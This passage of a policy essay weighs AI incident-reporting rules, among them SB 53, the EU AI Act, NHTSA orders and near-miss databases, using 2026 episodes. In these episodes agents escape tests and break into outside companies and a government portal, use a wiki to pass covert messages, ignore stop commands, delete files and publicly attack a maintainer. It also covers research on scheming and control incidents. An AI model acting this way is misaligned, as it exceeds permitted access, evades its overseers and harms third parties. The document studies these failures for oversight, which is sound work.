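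Arnold and Llerena thought that the agents might have deceived OpenAI, since they got around its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information. But the agents might equally have used every means available without hiding anything, and the public facts did not settle which. The exemption for tests probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the exercise to draw out hacking ability on set tasks, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena considered the last condition the hardest to meet. An agent that can hack without help raises the risk, but so do most improvements in AI, and this breach was far from causing mass injury.

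Suppose a developer's lawyers were 60% confident that an event involved deception, 80% confident that the test exemption did not apply and 30% confident that the event showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. If those judgements are independent, the chance that the event meets all three conditions is about 14%. The developer would have reasonable grounds for not filing, even though its lawyers thought two of the three conditions were probably met.

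The officials' reading is defensible, but the outcome is strange. The agents carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and escaped their developer's control, which are two of the three kinds of conduct SB 53 names in its definition of catastrophic risk. The incident lacked only damage on a huge scale, and a state would have little need for a report to learn of such damage.

California's attorney general pursued the matter by other means, first subpoenaing OpenAI (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*) and then suing the company on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state called the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleged that OpenAI had misled the public about how unsafe its products were. A subpoena can obtain far more information than SB 53's short form, but officials can only send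 one after they have heard of an incident, so subpoenas cannot replace a system that detects new failures.

In Europe, OpenAI notified the AI Office. It had good reasons to do so even if the law was unclear. The Code it had signed covers serious cybersecurity breaches, and the Commission had made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Saying nothing would also have been an awkward start with a regulator that was gaining the power to compel answers that August.

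Lawyers and policy analysts disagree about whether the Act required the notification. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, consider the breach reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, call the question unclear, noting that the breach arguably led to none of the Act's listed harms. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. The Act's wording alone seems to favor the doubters, because breaking into a company's servers is not obviously "serious harm to property".

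Fischer and Presta also report that the AI Office found OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office can demand technical documents from a provider and fine it for incomplete or misleading answers. The European authorities could therefore follow up on an early report, while California had no right to any report.

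### What a lower threshold would cover

A rule could extend beyond completed harm. It could cover dangerous behaviour that hurts nobody, such as an agent breaking out of a sandbox and then doing nothing, and near misses, where a safeguard or luck prevented the harm. It could also apply earlier in a model's life, to events in training, testing and the developer's internal use. Legislators can choose these separately, so a law might cover every internal test but require a report only when someone is injured.

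SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, went further than SB 53. It would have required a report within 72 hours of an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Qualifying events included a model acting autonomously in ways that no user had requested and a critical failure of the developer's technical controls. The Hugging Face breach fits both descriptions far better than it fits "deceptive techniques". Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho that the governor should have chosen the original. Even so, lawyers could have disputed whether an incident "demonstrably" increased the risk.

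OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California on 21 August 2026 to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company as the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. Including "potential" incidents is a real concession, because an incident could then count even if it caused no harm. But OpenAI would limit the duty to conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

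That wording describes the Hugging Face breach almost exactly and covers little else. A rule modelled on the last incident is easy to write and comply with, but it is a poor way to find different kinds of incident. An agent that sabotaged its own developer's research would not qualify, because no third party is involved. An agent that inserted malicious code into another organisation's software might not qualify either, if it exposed nothing confidential.

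*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026 by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, makes the broadest proposal. It recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. It also calls for independent investigations of the more serious events, including near misses, and more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. Developers would have to preserve specified data, plan how to fix each failure and share the lessons with the rest of the industry. Finally, it recommends testing *safe harbours*, legal protections for companies that report early and candidly.

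GovAI supports its case by noting that the public learned of the recent breakouts from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that the agents had attacked and voluntary statements by AI firms. Several jurisdictions already required incident reports, but none of these events came to light through those requirements.

The table applies the current laws and OpenAI's proposal to four events in which nobody is injured. The last event resembles the email deletions discussed earlier.

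| Event | State laws | EU duty for general-purpose models | OpenAI's proposed addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents escape a test and break into another company | No, according to California | Disputed | Yes |
| A thief copies a model's weights | No | Probably, but only under the Code and non-binding guidance | No |
| An agent inserts malicious code into an open-source project | Only if it also met every condition for deception | Unclear | Probably not |
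| An agent ignores a command to stop and deletes files, which the user restores | No | No | No |

None of these rules would require reports of the harmless, repeated failures in which an analyst could find a pattern soonest. The state laws and the EU's duty for general-purpose models exist mainly to alert a government to an emergency, which is a legitimate purpose but needs a different threshold from early detection.

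### The case for a narrow rule

The most familiar objection to a lower threshold is the added burden, but this objection is weak for the reports themselves, because a form with four fields takes little time. Arnold and Llerena argue that a wide category is reasonable as long as reports are this light, and that narrow categories should be kept for more burdensome disclosures. A narrow rule can even take more work to apply. A company needs both lawyers and engineers to decide whether an event shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", possibly while the incident is still going on, whereas it can decide much more quickly whether an agent left its sandbox.

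A stronger objection is that "near miss" is vague when applied to AI agents. The term seems clear in aviation, where the distance between two aircraft can be measured, but AI agents misbehave in small ways all the time. Arnold and Llerena note METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If each attempt counts as a near miss, a developer running thousands of agents could have to send the state more reports in a day than anyone would read in a year. If only alarming attempts count, the developer again has to judge which ones are alarming.

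Legislators could reduce this problem by basing the threshold on whether a safeguard failed. If an agent tries to reach the internet and the sandbox stops it, the developer would only need to count the attempt. If the agent gets past the sandbox and a second safeguard catches it, the developer would file a report, whether or not any harm followed. Engineers can usually tell from their logs which of these happened, without deciding what the agent intended. The test would miss failures that no safeguard was in place to stop, so a rule would still need a general category for unexpected and dangerous behaviour.

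Vague thresholds lead to overload, and the earlier arithmetic showed that a steady flow of unrelated reports can make a wide rule slower than a narrow one. The severity of the problem depends on who must report. A near-miss rule for every business that uses a chatbot would produce more reports than a state agency could handle. The three state laws cover only a handful of frontier developers, and if each filed 20 reports a month, a small team could read them all. The team would still need the right skills. SB 53 sends its reports to California's Office of Emergency Services. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement the law, lists the triage of incident information among the design choices that will shape the state's approach for years.

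The hardest objection to answer is that a wider reporting duty gives companies less reason to look for incidents. California's deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that keeps poor logs discovers few incidents and has little to report. Lowering the threshold makes every additional discovery a possible legal problem. Arnold and Llerena describe the same danger for risk assessments. If findings must be reported and no rule sets a minimum standard for assessments, the easiest course is to do fewer of them or do them badly.

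SB 53 already has this weakness. Normally every three months, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, so a developer that does few assessments will have little to report. Each developer must also publish a plan for identifying critical safety incidents, but it writes that plan itself.

A duty to monitor would help more than narrowing the threshold, because a company can avoid finding serious incidents as well as minor ones. OpenAI's proposal includes such a duty, and GovAI's rules on preserving data would let an investigator check afterwards what a company could have known. Arnold and Llerena would also let companies submit some information in anonymous and aggregated form, so that a developer is not punished for looking harder than its competitors.

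These objections are mostly about how soon a company must file a report, how much the report must contain and who sees it. They do not show that harmless failures are uninformative. A legislature can meet many of the objections by setting different reporting rules for different kinds of events, as regulators of drugs and vehicles have done for years.

### Fast and slow reports

US drug law requires companies to sort reports by whether a reaction is serious and whether it is unexpected. A reaction is *serious* if, for example, it kills a patient, threatens their life, puts them in hospital or causes lasting disability. It is *unexpected* if the drug's official label does not list it, or lists only a milder or less specific form. For example, the death of liver tissue is unexpected if the label mentions only raised liver enzymes.

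When a drug reaction is both serious and unexpected, the manufacturer must report it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 calendar days. Other reactions generally go into periodic reports, due every quarter for the first three years after approval and then once a year. A known side effect that puts someone in hospital can wait for the periodic report, as can a new but trivial rash. The agency receives both, and its analysts can look for patterns in them later.

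The same arrangement would suit AI well, because an early warning system is meant to detect novel events. Arnold and Llerena reach a similar conclusion without making the comparison. They would base reporting on what is most likely to change how the government or the public understands a risk, with high priority for unexpected events. They expect some events to matter less once people understand them.

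Suppose a developer's logs for one month show that the first safeguard blocked 10,000 attempts by agents to do something forbidden. In 20 more cases, that safeguard failed and a later one stopped the agent. One of the 20 involved a method that nobody at the company had seen before. Under a two-speed rule, the developer would report that case within days, describe the other 19 in a quarterly report, and give the 10,000 as a total, broken down by type. Under SB 53 as it stands, the developer would probably report none of them.

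The label is one of two features of the drug system that would be difficult to copy. A drug company cannot list every conceivable reaction to avoid urgent reports, because the FDA reviews the label and doctors read it before they prescribe. AI developers write their own descriptions of what their models may do wrong. A developer could declare that its agents "may take unintended actions", and almost nothing would then count as unexpected. An AI version of the rule would need a regulator or other independent body to maintain the list of known failures and keep it specific.

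The other problem is a known failure that becomes more common. If an update makes agents ignore stop commands ten times as often, each case still matches an entry on the list, so none counts as urgent. The quarterly report would show the increase if it included counts for each model version, but three months is a long wait for software that may change every few weeks. A third trigger would help by requiring an immediate report whenever the frequency of a known failure rises by more than a set amount.

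Road safety uses a different model, in which the severity of a crash determines how quickly a company must report it. In 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a standing order to companies that make or operate vehicles with automated driving systems or advanced driver assistance. The order covers crashes in which the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company cannot avoid reporting by showing that the software switched off just before the crash. This rule also means the company and the agency need not argue over whether the software was to blame.

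The original order required companies to report the more serious crashes within a day, including any that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, required a tow truck or involved a pedestrian or cyclist. Companies running automated driving systems, such as robotaxi operators, also had to report their other crashes monthly, including minor scrapes. No monthly report was required for crashes involving driver assistance, where a human is supposed to be watching the road. The agency thus required broader reporting for the newer, less familiar technology.

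NHTSA relaxed the order in an amendment that took effect in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report the more serious crashes. Robotaxi operators don't have to report a crash that causes only property damage unless the damage exceeds $1,000. A crash involving driver assistance no longer has to be reported just because a vehicle was towed.

The change saves work, but losing reports of minor damage hurts early detection more than it may seem. A robotaxi that misjudges the distance to a parked trailer may scratch it several times before the same error injures someone, and the new rule removes those scratches from the record.

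Analysts also need to be careful with counts that span June 2025, when the reporting threshold rose. Suppose a fleet had 100 reportable crashes a month under the old rule, and 30 of them fall below the new threshold. The count drops to 70, an apparent improvement of 30%, although the vehicles drive just as they did before. If the fleet then grows by 43%, the count returns to about 100 and nothing appears to have changed. To compare the two periods, an analyst has to apply the stricter rule to both.

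That is easier for some of the changes than for others. NHTSA's records show whether an airbag went off and whether a vehicle was towed, so an analyst can remove from the older data the crashes that qualified only because of towing. The records show whether there was property damage but not its cost, so nobody can reliably tell which of the older minor crashes would have met the $1,000 threshold. Operators of an AI incident database who expect to revise its threshold should record the facts behind each condition, not just that the event qualified.

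## Choosing between mandatory reports, voluntary reports and active search

A reporting threshold determines which events qualify, but a qualifying event enters the database only if someone reports or finds it. The chance that this happens, *q* in the earlier formula, depends on who has to act. Under a mandatory scheme, companies face a penalty if they fail to report. A voluntary scheme relies on people choosing to report. In *active surveillance*, analysts search logs, public posts or other records for incidents instead of waiting for reports.

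Each channel misses some failures. Developers can log what their agents do on their own servers, so requiring them to report can uncover failures that no user sees, provided the developers look for them and the law covers them. Users know what they asked for and what they got instead, which logs may not make clear, but they have little reason to report an annoyance to a government. People who search for incidents don't need anyone's cooperation, but they find only failures that left a trace in records they can read.

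### What makes people report

Wei and Heim examined incident reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe a reporting system by seven features: its policy goal, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, how far a risk must have developed (from a hazard to harm), whether reporting is mandatory, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and what happens after a report arrives.

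The policy goal, which can be to learn from failures or to hold someone responsible for them, affects most of the other choices. Wei and Heim found few systems with both goals, because a company that expects a fine has reason not to report. They suggest running a separate system for each goal.

Mandatory systems generally cover severe harm and can supply most of the data on it. By one estimate that Wei and Heim cite, manufacturers that are legally required to report send 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the FDA's central database. A duty to report can also change behaviour. State laws requiring companies to report data breaches to the attorney general cut identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average, possibly because firms became more careful.

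Companies also exploit gaps in reporting duties. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1%. When NHTSA's rules on defect documents were unclear, carmakers denied that defects existed, and one later recalled vehicles for the problem the agency had identified. A vague threshold can therefore make companies less likely to report even events that the legislature meant to include.

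A penalty for failing to report is a weaker incentive when the state is unlikely to discover the missing report. Suppose a developer finds a reportable incident and sees a 10% chance that the state would otherwise hear of it. Under California's maximum penalty of $1 million, not reporting costs the developer $100,000 on average. If filing a report adds a 5% chance of losing a $20 million lawsuit, filing costs $1 million on average. Tripling the penalty would not make filing the less expensive choice, but tripling it and raising the chance of discovery to 50% would. A safe harbour that kept the report out of court would also make filing less expensive than not reporting. Apart from the California penalty, these figures are invented, and they leave out the damage to a company's reputation when a concealed incident comes to light.

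Wei and Heim found that most near-miss reporting systems are voluntary, and that researchers agree nobody should be punished for reporting their own near misses. The potential supply of reports is large. In one hospital study, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and about 82% caused none.

People still often stay silent because they fear reprisals or damage to their reputation, and some of this fear persists even when a reporting system is fully anonymous. Anonymity also prevents investigators from asking the reporter follow-up questions.

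People also tend to report problems to the business they bought from. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers who had reported a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. A government web form for AI incidents would probably miss most of the problems users notice unless the companies that run chatbots and agents also forwarded the complaints they receive.

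### Aviation's confidential channel

The best-known voluntary system is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which since 1975 has collected reports from people who work in US aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates the industry, but it handed the system to NASA, which has no power to punish airlines or pilots. A pilot who sets the wrong altitude and corrects it in time can tell NASA what happened. NASA removes the details that identify the pilot, and the FAA cannot use the report in enforcement, with certain exceptions.

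Wei and Heim attribute the system's success to these protections and to the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in the design. NASA also regularly issues feedback on the hazards it finds, so people can see that their reports are used. By 2023 the system had received more than two million reports, an average of roughly 800 a week, and some of the information in them was not available from any other source.

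ASRS is useful for identifying failure modes but poor for estimating how often they occur. Legal protection may make pilots more likely to report mistakes they fear being punished for than faults nobody would blame them for. A rise in one kind of report could therefore mean that pilots have become more worried about enforcement.

This design may not work as well in other industries. The US rail regulator set up a similar confidential system for reporting close calls, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railroad companies joined. Some later left because they considered it ineffective.

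Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information. Their staff have almost no unions, whereas unions help to run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes. AI failures also occur across many industries. A close relationship between the companies and the agency could also lead the agency to serve the industry's interests.

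ASRS accepts reports from individuals, a feature that would be fairly easy to copy. An engineer who sees an agent get past a safeguard could report it without waiting for the company's lawyers to decide whether the incident met a legal definition. This would work only if the engineer were protected from the employer as well as from the state.

Safe harbours for companies are harder to design. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that a candid report can help a plaintiff or prosecutor. Blanket immunity would encourage candour but could leave victims without a remedy. A narrower rule could stop courts from using the report itself while leaving the underlying logs available as evidence. It would encourage less reporting than full immunity, but a company could not escape liability by reporting an incident.

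### Four late disclosures in 2026

AI developers disclosed several incidents voluntarily in 2026. These disclosures can show how well voluntary reporting works without a strong duty to report. In the four cases below, AI agents acted on real outside systems without permission. The delays run from the first event until the public learned of it. The table gives a range where only the month of an event is known.

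| Episode | First event | How it became known | Public by | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent breaks into an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI emailed the agency | 24 September | About 14 weeks |
| Google's Gemini breaks into three companies during a test | May | Google confirmed a newspaper's report | 18 September | 16 to 20 weeks |
| OpenAI agents use a German wiki as a message board | May | Outside researchers found the edits | 4 September | 14 to 18 weeks |
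| Anthropic model submits forms to a live US visa website | May | Anthropic disclosed it | Early October | 18 to 23 weeks |

The Australian case has the most detailed timeline, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs from emails and messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, then hacked into a statistics portal run by Services Australia. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs, but did not tell Services Australia until 10 September.

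OpenAI sent its message to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff found it almost 36 hours later and spent the next few days checking whether the software flaw it described was real. That was a reasonable response to a "security vulnerability", but it mattered more that an agent had attacked a government server during ordinary research. Australia's AI Safety Institute, which was better placed to recognise this, did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email.

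Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 24 September 2026). Four days later, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and acknowledged that it should have handled its response better. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. Wei and Heim recommend a phased reporting duty for this situation, in which the company files a brief early report and can amend it later.

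A short deadline would have helped less than the angry public seemed to believe. Of the 97 days between the breach and 24 September, up to 54 passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, and at least 29 more before it sent the email. A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have cut the total by about 26 days, to 71.

Anthropic had a similar problem with another incident. Hoefer describes a model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company detected the tip only in late September and told the police in early October. Nearly all the delay came before the company knew, so better monitoring would have shortened it more than a stricter reporting deadline.

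In the Gemini case, at least part of the delay came after discovery. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that the testing company Irregular was running a hacking exercise against a fictional company that shared its name with a real one, and that the model unexpectedly had internet access. Gemini guessed passwords in one intrusion and used credentials from a public code repository in the other two, then stopped when it identified the companies as real. Irregular told the affected AI labs in late July. Google said it had contacted the companies, but it confirmed the incidents publicly only after *The Wall Street Journal* learned of them.

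Labs should tell the victims, but three companies that each hear about their own intrusion cannot see that other labs' models have done the same thing. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) explains that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed breaches separately over seven weeks, although Irregular attributed them all to the same issue. Someone reading each announcement separately could reasonably think that four labs had independently lost control of their models. The shared cause was largely a badly configured test environment, which calls for a different remedy than a loss of control would.

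Volunteers at a German wiki had some of the evidence of unauthorised AI activity months before anyone recognised it. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes more than 15,000 edits, some under names such as "OpenAIResearcher". Moderators were deleting the pages in June. Two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the activity in late August because they were looking for unauthorised AI behaviour. OpenAI acknowledged the incident and the need for more transparency after the story appeared (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026).

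Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, argues that OpenAI knew about the wiki before its agents attacked Hugging Face, partly because visits from the company's internet addresses came just before the activity stopped. This evidence is suggestive but circumstantial. Mowshowitz also argues that outsiders who didn't know about the wiki incident lacked important information, because the agents involved in it had been doing harmless web searches, whereas those that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test. Anyone who knew only about the later attack could have blamed the test for the agents' behaviour.

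Three of the four episodes in the table had begun by the end of May. An analyst who waited for three reports could in principle have seen a pattern then, but only with access to the records of several companies and the wiki. An analyst relying on public disclosures of these four episodes would not have had three reports until about 24 September, nearly 17 weeks later. Counting the Hugging Face breach and the other labs' testing incidents would move that date to early August, although several of those incidents shared one cause. The calculation also relies on hindsight, since nobody had defined the category in May.

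Disclosure also prompts other people to search. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) notes that developers quickly found similar, previously undiscovered incidents after the Hugging Face breach. A month after the wiki story, the Wikimedia Foundation published its own investigation, which had found unpublished edits to Wikipedia by OpenAI agents and failed attempts to compromise a note-taking tool (Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*). A confidential notice to one victim cannot have this effect because other organisations do not learn what to look for.

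### Who can read the reports

The White House responded to the Anthropic incidents by saying that developers must disclose incidents immediately. According to Hoefer, the White House's new AI task force then assigned Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a channel for labs to alert the government to events such as hacks and breaches. The next day, the National Security Agency, the standards institute NIST and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents in the training and evaluation of AI agents.

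The voluntary practices cover much more than the state laws do. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight its operator put in place, even if nobody outside the company is affected. A "control near-miss" is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. The visa form case appears to be a control incident, although nobody was hurt and the State Department processed none of the 20 applications.

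The definition excludes cases where an attacker's instructions were the main cause, such as text hidden in a web page to hijack an agent. This separates spontaneous failures from attacks, but a company may not know which occurred when it first reports. Under the practices, companies should also preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to alter, investigate root causes and strengthen controls before restarting a system. An analyst would learn far more from the resulting records than from California's short form.

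In the United States, then, the broadest definitions of what to report carry the weakest duty to report it. Companies may still cooperate to stay on good terms with the White House, but such reports are likely to concern events that officials would probably hear about anyway. The incentive is weakest for failures known only to the company, where voluntary reporting matters most.

New York's RAISE Act will make incident reporting mandatory from January 2027, but this will do little for outside analysts because, as Mengesha and colleagues noted, the law does not require the state to publish the reports. The act also created an office, DIGIT, to monitor incidents and enforce the law. If DIGIT does not share the reports, only its own staff will be able to look for patterns in them. A researcher studying agents that ignore stop commands would not know whether the state had received 40 reports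 of such behavior or none.

There are good reasons to withhold parts of a report, but they don't justify withholding all of it. The report may describe an unpatched security hole, and a company that expects publication may write as little as possible. DIGIT could keep the narratives confidential and publish quarterly counts by type of failure, kind of system and whether a safeguard had worked. With only a few companies reporting, it would have to combine some categories to avoid revealing who had filed what. Other developers could use even coarse counts to decide which of their own logs to check.

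### Searching public posts

Active search can begin without a law or a company's consent. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) searched X, formerly Twitter, for signs of *scheming*, defined in the paper as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from those of an AI system's developers or users. It also counted related behaviour that was only covert or only misaligned, such as an agent openly ignoring a direct instruction.

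They collected posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting either scheming or an emotional reaction such as shock, and included an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. The image or link often gave them a transcript to examine. A cheap language model then discarded clearly irrelevant posts but was told to keep anything doubtful. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the rest from 0 to 9. To qualify, a post had to score at least 5, which meant that it showed clear evidence of misaligned or covert behaviour and that a mundane explanation was less plausible.

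Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, the search collected 3,391,950 posts. The first model kept 183,420 of them, and 895 of those scored 5 or more. Merging posts about the same event and removing experiments left 698 incidents. In the highest-scoring incident, an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent published a blog post attacking him. The agent's owner later shared its instructions, which did not call for such a post.

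The monthly number of incidents rose from 65 to 319, a factor of 4.9. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of only 1.7, and the number that combined AI with a negative reaction rose by a factor of 1.3. Shaffer Shane and colleagues therefore reject the explanation that people were just talking about AI more. But they had no measure of how many people were running agents. If that number grew fivefold, the risk per run might not have changed. Users may also have become more likely to post a transcript when an agent misbehaved.

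The total depends heavily on the cutoff. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so raising the minimum to 6 would leave 182. To test the scoring, two human experts rated 52 posts. Their agreement with each other was 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement, and Opus 4.6's agreement with their consensus was 0.77. That is good for a difficult judgement, but raters could still disagree about posts near the cutoff.

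False positives are a larger concern because the second model had to reject so many posts. If it wrongly accepted only 0.2% of the irrelevant ones, about 365 of the 895 reports would be false. A test on 52 posts is too small to rule out an error rate that low. Even if the model had made no mistakes in the test, its true error rate could be nearly 6% by the rule of three. False positives are less likely to explain the trend, because at a constant error rate they would have grown only about as fast as the number of posts scored.

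The transcripts also vary in quality. Shaffer Shane and colleagues regard a chatbot's own share links as reliable because users cannot doctor them, but people can fake screenshots or leave out the instruction that provoked the behaviour. The scoring prompt penalised jokes, promotions and unclear context, though a careful hoax could still get through. Merging posts creates errors when it leaves two accounts of one event separate or combines two similar events into one.

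Many X users work with AI or follow debates about its safety, and they can recognise an agent that claims to have run a test it never ran. A pensioner whose banking assistant does something similar is less likely to post a screenshot. The search also finds only deceptions that someone noticed, which may come from less capable systems or more attentive users.

Even so, the method found many incidents of a kind that conventional databases underrepresent. News-based collections tend to cover incidents with human stories and measurable harm, while much of the behaviour found this way was technical and minor. Active search can also pick up incidents much sooner than news-based catalogues, potentially within minutes of a post. For early detection, such a search is best used to suggest failure modes that an investigator can then look for in developers' logs.

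### Systems outside the developers' reach

Anyone can download an *open-weight* model, whose publisher has released its weights, and run it on their own computer. The publisher then has no logs of what the model does and cannot report incidents it does not see. Matias and Zhang argue that incident reporting should therefore cover the whole supply chain, including the companies and individuals who deploy models.

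They also criticise thresholds based on the computing power used to train a model. An agent's danger depends partly on how independently it acts, where people use it and which tools it can control. Hundreds of thousands of agent tools were available by early 2026, and half of the agents people downloaded were designed for unconstrained environments. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The three state laws generally don't require the operator of such a system to report unless the operator is also a frontier developer.

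Extending the frontier laws to every user would be impractical, since a small business that uses an open model to sort invoices has no safety team. Matias and Zhang suggest reporting rules that depend on an AI system's autonomy, context and tools. For example, a hospital whose agent can change prescriptions might have a duty to report, while the invoice-sorting business would only be given an easy way to report voluntarily.

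Pesticide regulation is a closer precedent than aviation for this part of the problem, because manufacturers sell pesticides through long supply chains and the people harmed may be farm workers or consumers who never handled the product. Wei and Heim describe how workers, doctors, laboratories, hospitals and poison control centres report to several government agencies, so no single participant has to recognise the whole pattern.

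Another difficulty is that the public rarely knows which agency is responsible. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center addresses this by accepting reports of chemical spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and passing each one to the relevant authority. A similar contact point for AI would have given the German wiki's moderators somewhere to send a sample of the strange pages in June. They might not have used it, since deleting unwanted pages is routine work for them.

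### Combining the channels

In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues for combining mandatory reports from organisations, voluntary reports from individuals and groups, and *citizen reports* from the public, journalists and watchdogs. At the time, no US state had adopted an AI incident law, and CSET could find only two organisations that actively collected incidents from the public.

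CSET uses evidence from other sectors to argue that one channel is not enough. Voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. In cybersecurity, the US government moved from voluntary standards towards mandates in selected areas. Transport has independent boards that investigate accidents and recommend changes, and CSET wants an equivalent for AI. It also proposes that one authority set minimum standards for the contents of a report and that each agency adapt them, so that reports from different channels can be combined.

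The gain from adding a channel depends on how much it overlaps with the others. In the earlier example, the near-miss rule captured 2.5% of all failures, so the third report was expected after about 120 failures. Suppose a search of public posts independently finds 2% of all failures. The chance that at least one channel catches a given failure is 1 − 0.975 × 0.98, or about 4.5%, and the expected number of failures before the third distinct incident falls to about 67. If the people who post about failures are the same ones who fill in forms, the search adds little. A second public web form would probably have this problem, but developers' logs and wiki moderators can supply evidence that the first form would never receive.

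## Recording reports so that they can be counted

A second reporting channel adds information only if analysts can tell when two reports describe the same event and when two different events show the same failure. Someone must first turn each report into a record, deciding where one incident ends and the next begins, which system was involved, what it did, how much harm followed and when. Poor decisions at this stage can hide a real pattern or create a false one.

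### Incidents, issues and variants

The AI Incident Database distinguishes reports from incidents. A *report* is a document, such as a news article or a court filing, and an *incident* is the event it describes. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives the example of a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance. If a local newspaper covers the obstruction and a regulator later investigates it, the database should hold two reports and one incident.

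*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed two further categories. After two years, the database's editors had a backlog of submissions that described a risk but no harmful event. At least nine concerned facial recognition that Israeli forces used at Palestinian checkpoints, and none of these included a known case of the system misidentifying someone. The paper proposed filing such submissions under *issue*, defined as an alleged harm that has not yet occurred or that nobody has yet detected.

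This second tier keeps reports that fail the main threshold. If a misidentification were discovered, editors could attach the nine earlier reports to a new incident, and an investigator would have a history to work from. McGregor and colleagues also thought the tier could be useful under future reporting laws, which could waive penalties for companies that disclose an event before its classification is settled.

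A *variant* is a separate event that involves the same system as a known incident, with similar causes and similar harm. If a checkpoint camera misidentified 500 people, editors could write one full record and list the other 499 cases as variants. Variants help with early detection because they show that a failure recurs, but anyone who counts only incident numbers will miss them. Because variants must involve the same system, if two agents from different developers ignore stop commands in the same way, the events are not variants of each other, and an analyst needs another way to connect them.

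In the database, Atherton and McGregor count a near miss as "near harm" only if something outside the system prevented the damage. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but a robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not. The database would probably also exclude an agent that escapes its sandbox but is stopped by a second built-in safeguard. This rule is reasonable for a public catalogue, whose editors rarely hear of such events, but a regulator that copied it would miss some of the most useful warnings.

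### Too many records or too few

The OECD's monitor handles duplicates automatically. For each new event, software finds the ten most similar summaries already on file, and a language model checks whether any of them covers the same event. The monitor adds news articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to appear as separate events. For example, a death linked to a chatbot may return to the news months later when the family sues, and again when the case settles.

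Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for cases of chatbots and self-harm and found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, nearly a tenfold rise. After they removed duplicates and stories that described a general trend, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025, too few to show a trend.

Merging too much is the more dangerous error for early detection. An analyst who investigates a false pattern will soon notice that five entries describe the same lawsuit, but nobody is likely to look inside a single entry for five separate events. Paeth and colleagues describe vehicle crashes that investigators had grouped together, which left editors with no details to tell them apart. It is safer to link suspected duplicates and keep the original records, so that someone can separate them later. For AI agents, a number identifying each run would resolve most suspected duplicates,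 including those in which a user and a developer report the same event.

### Facts that editors cannot establish

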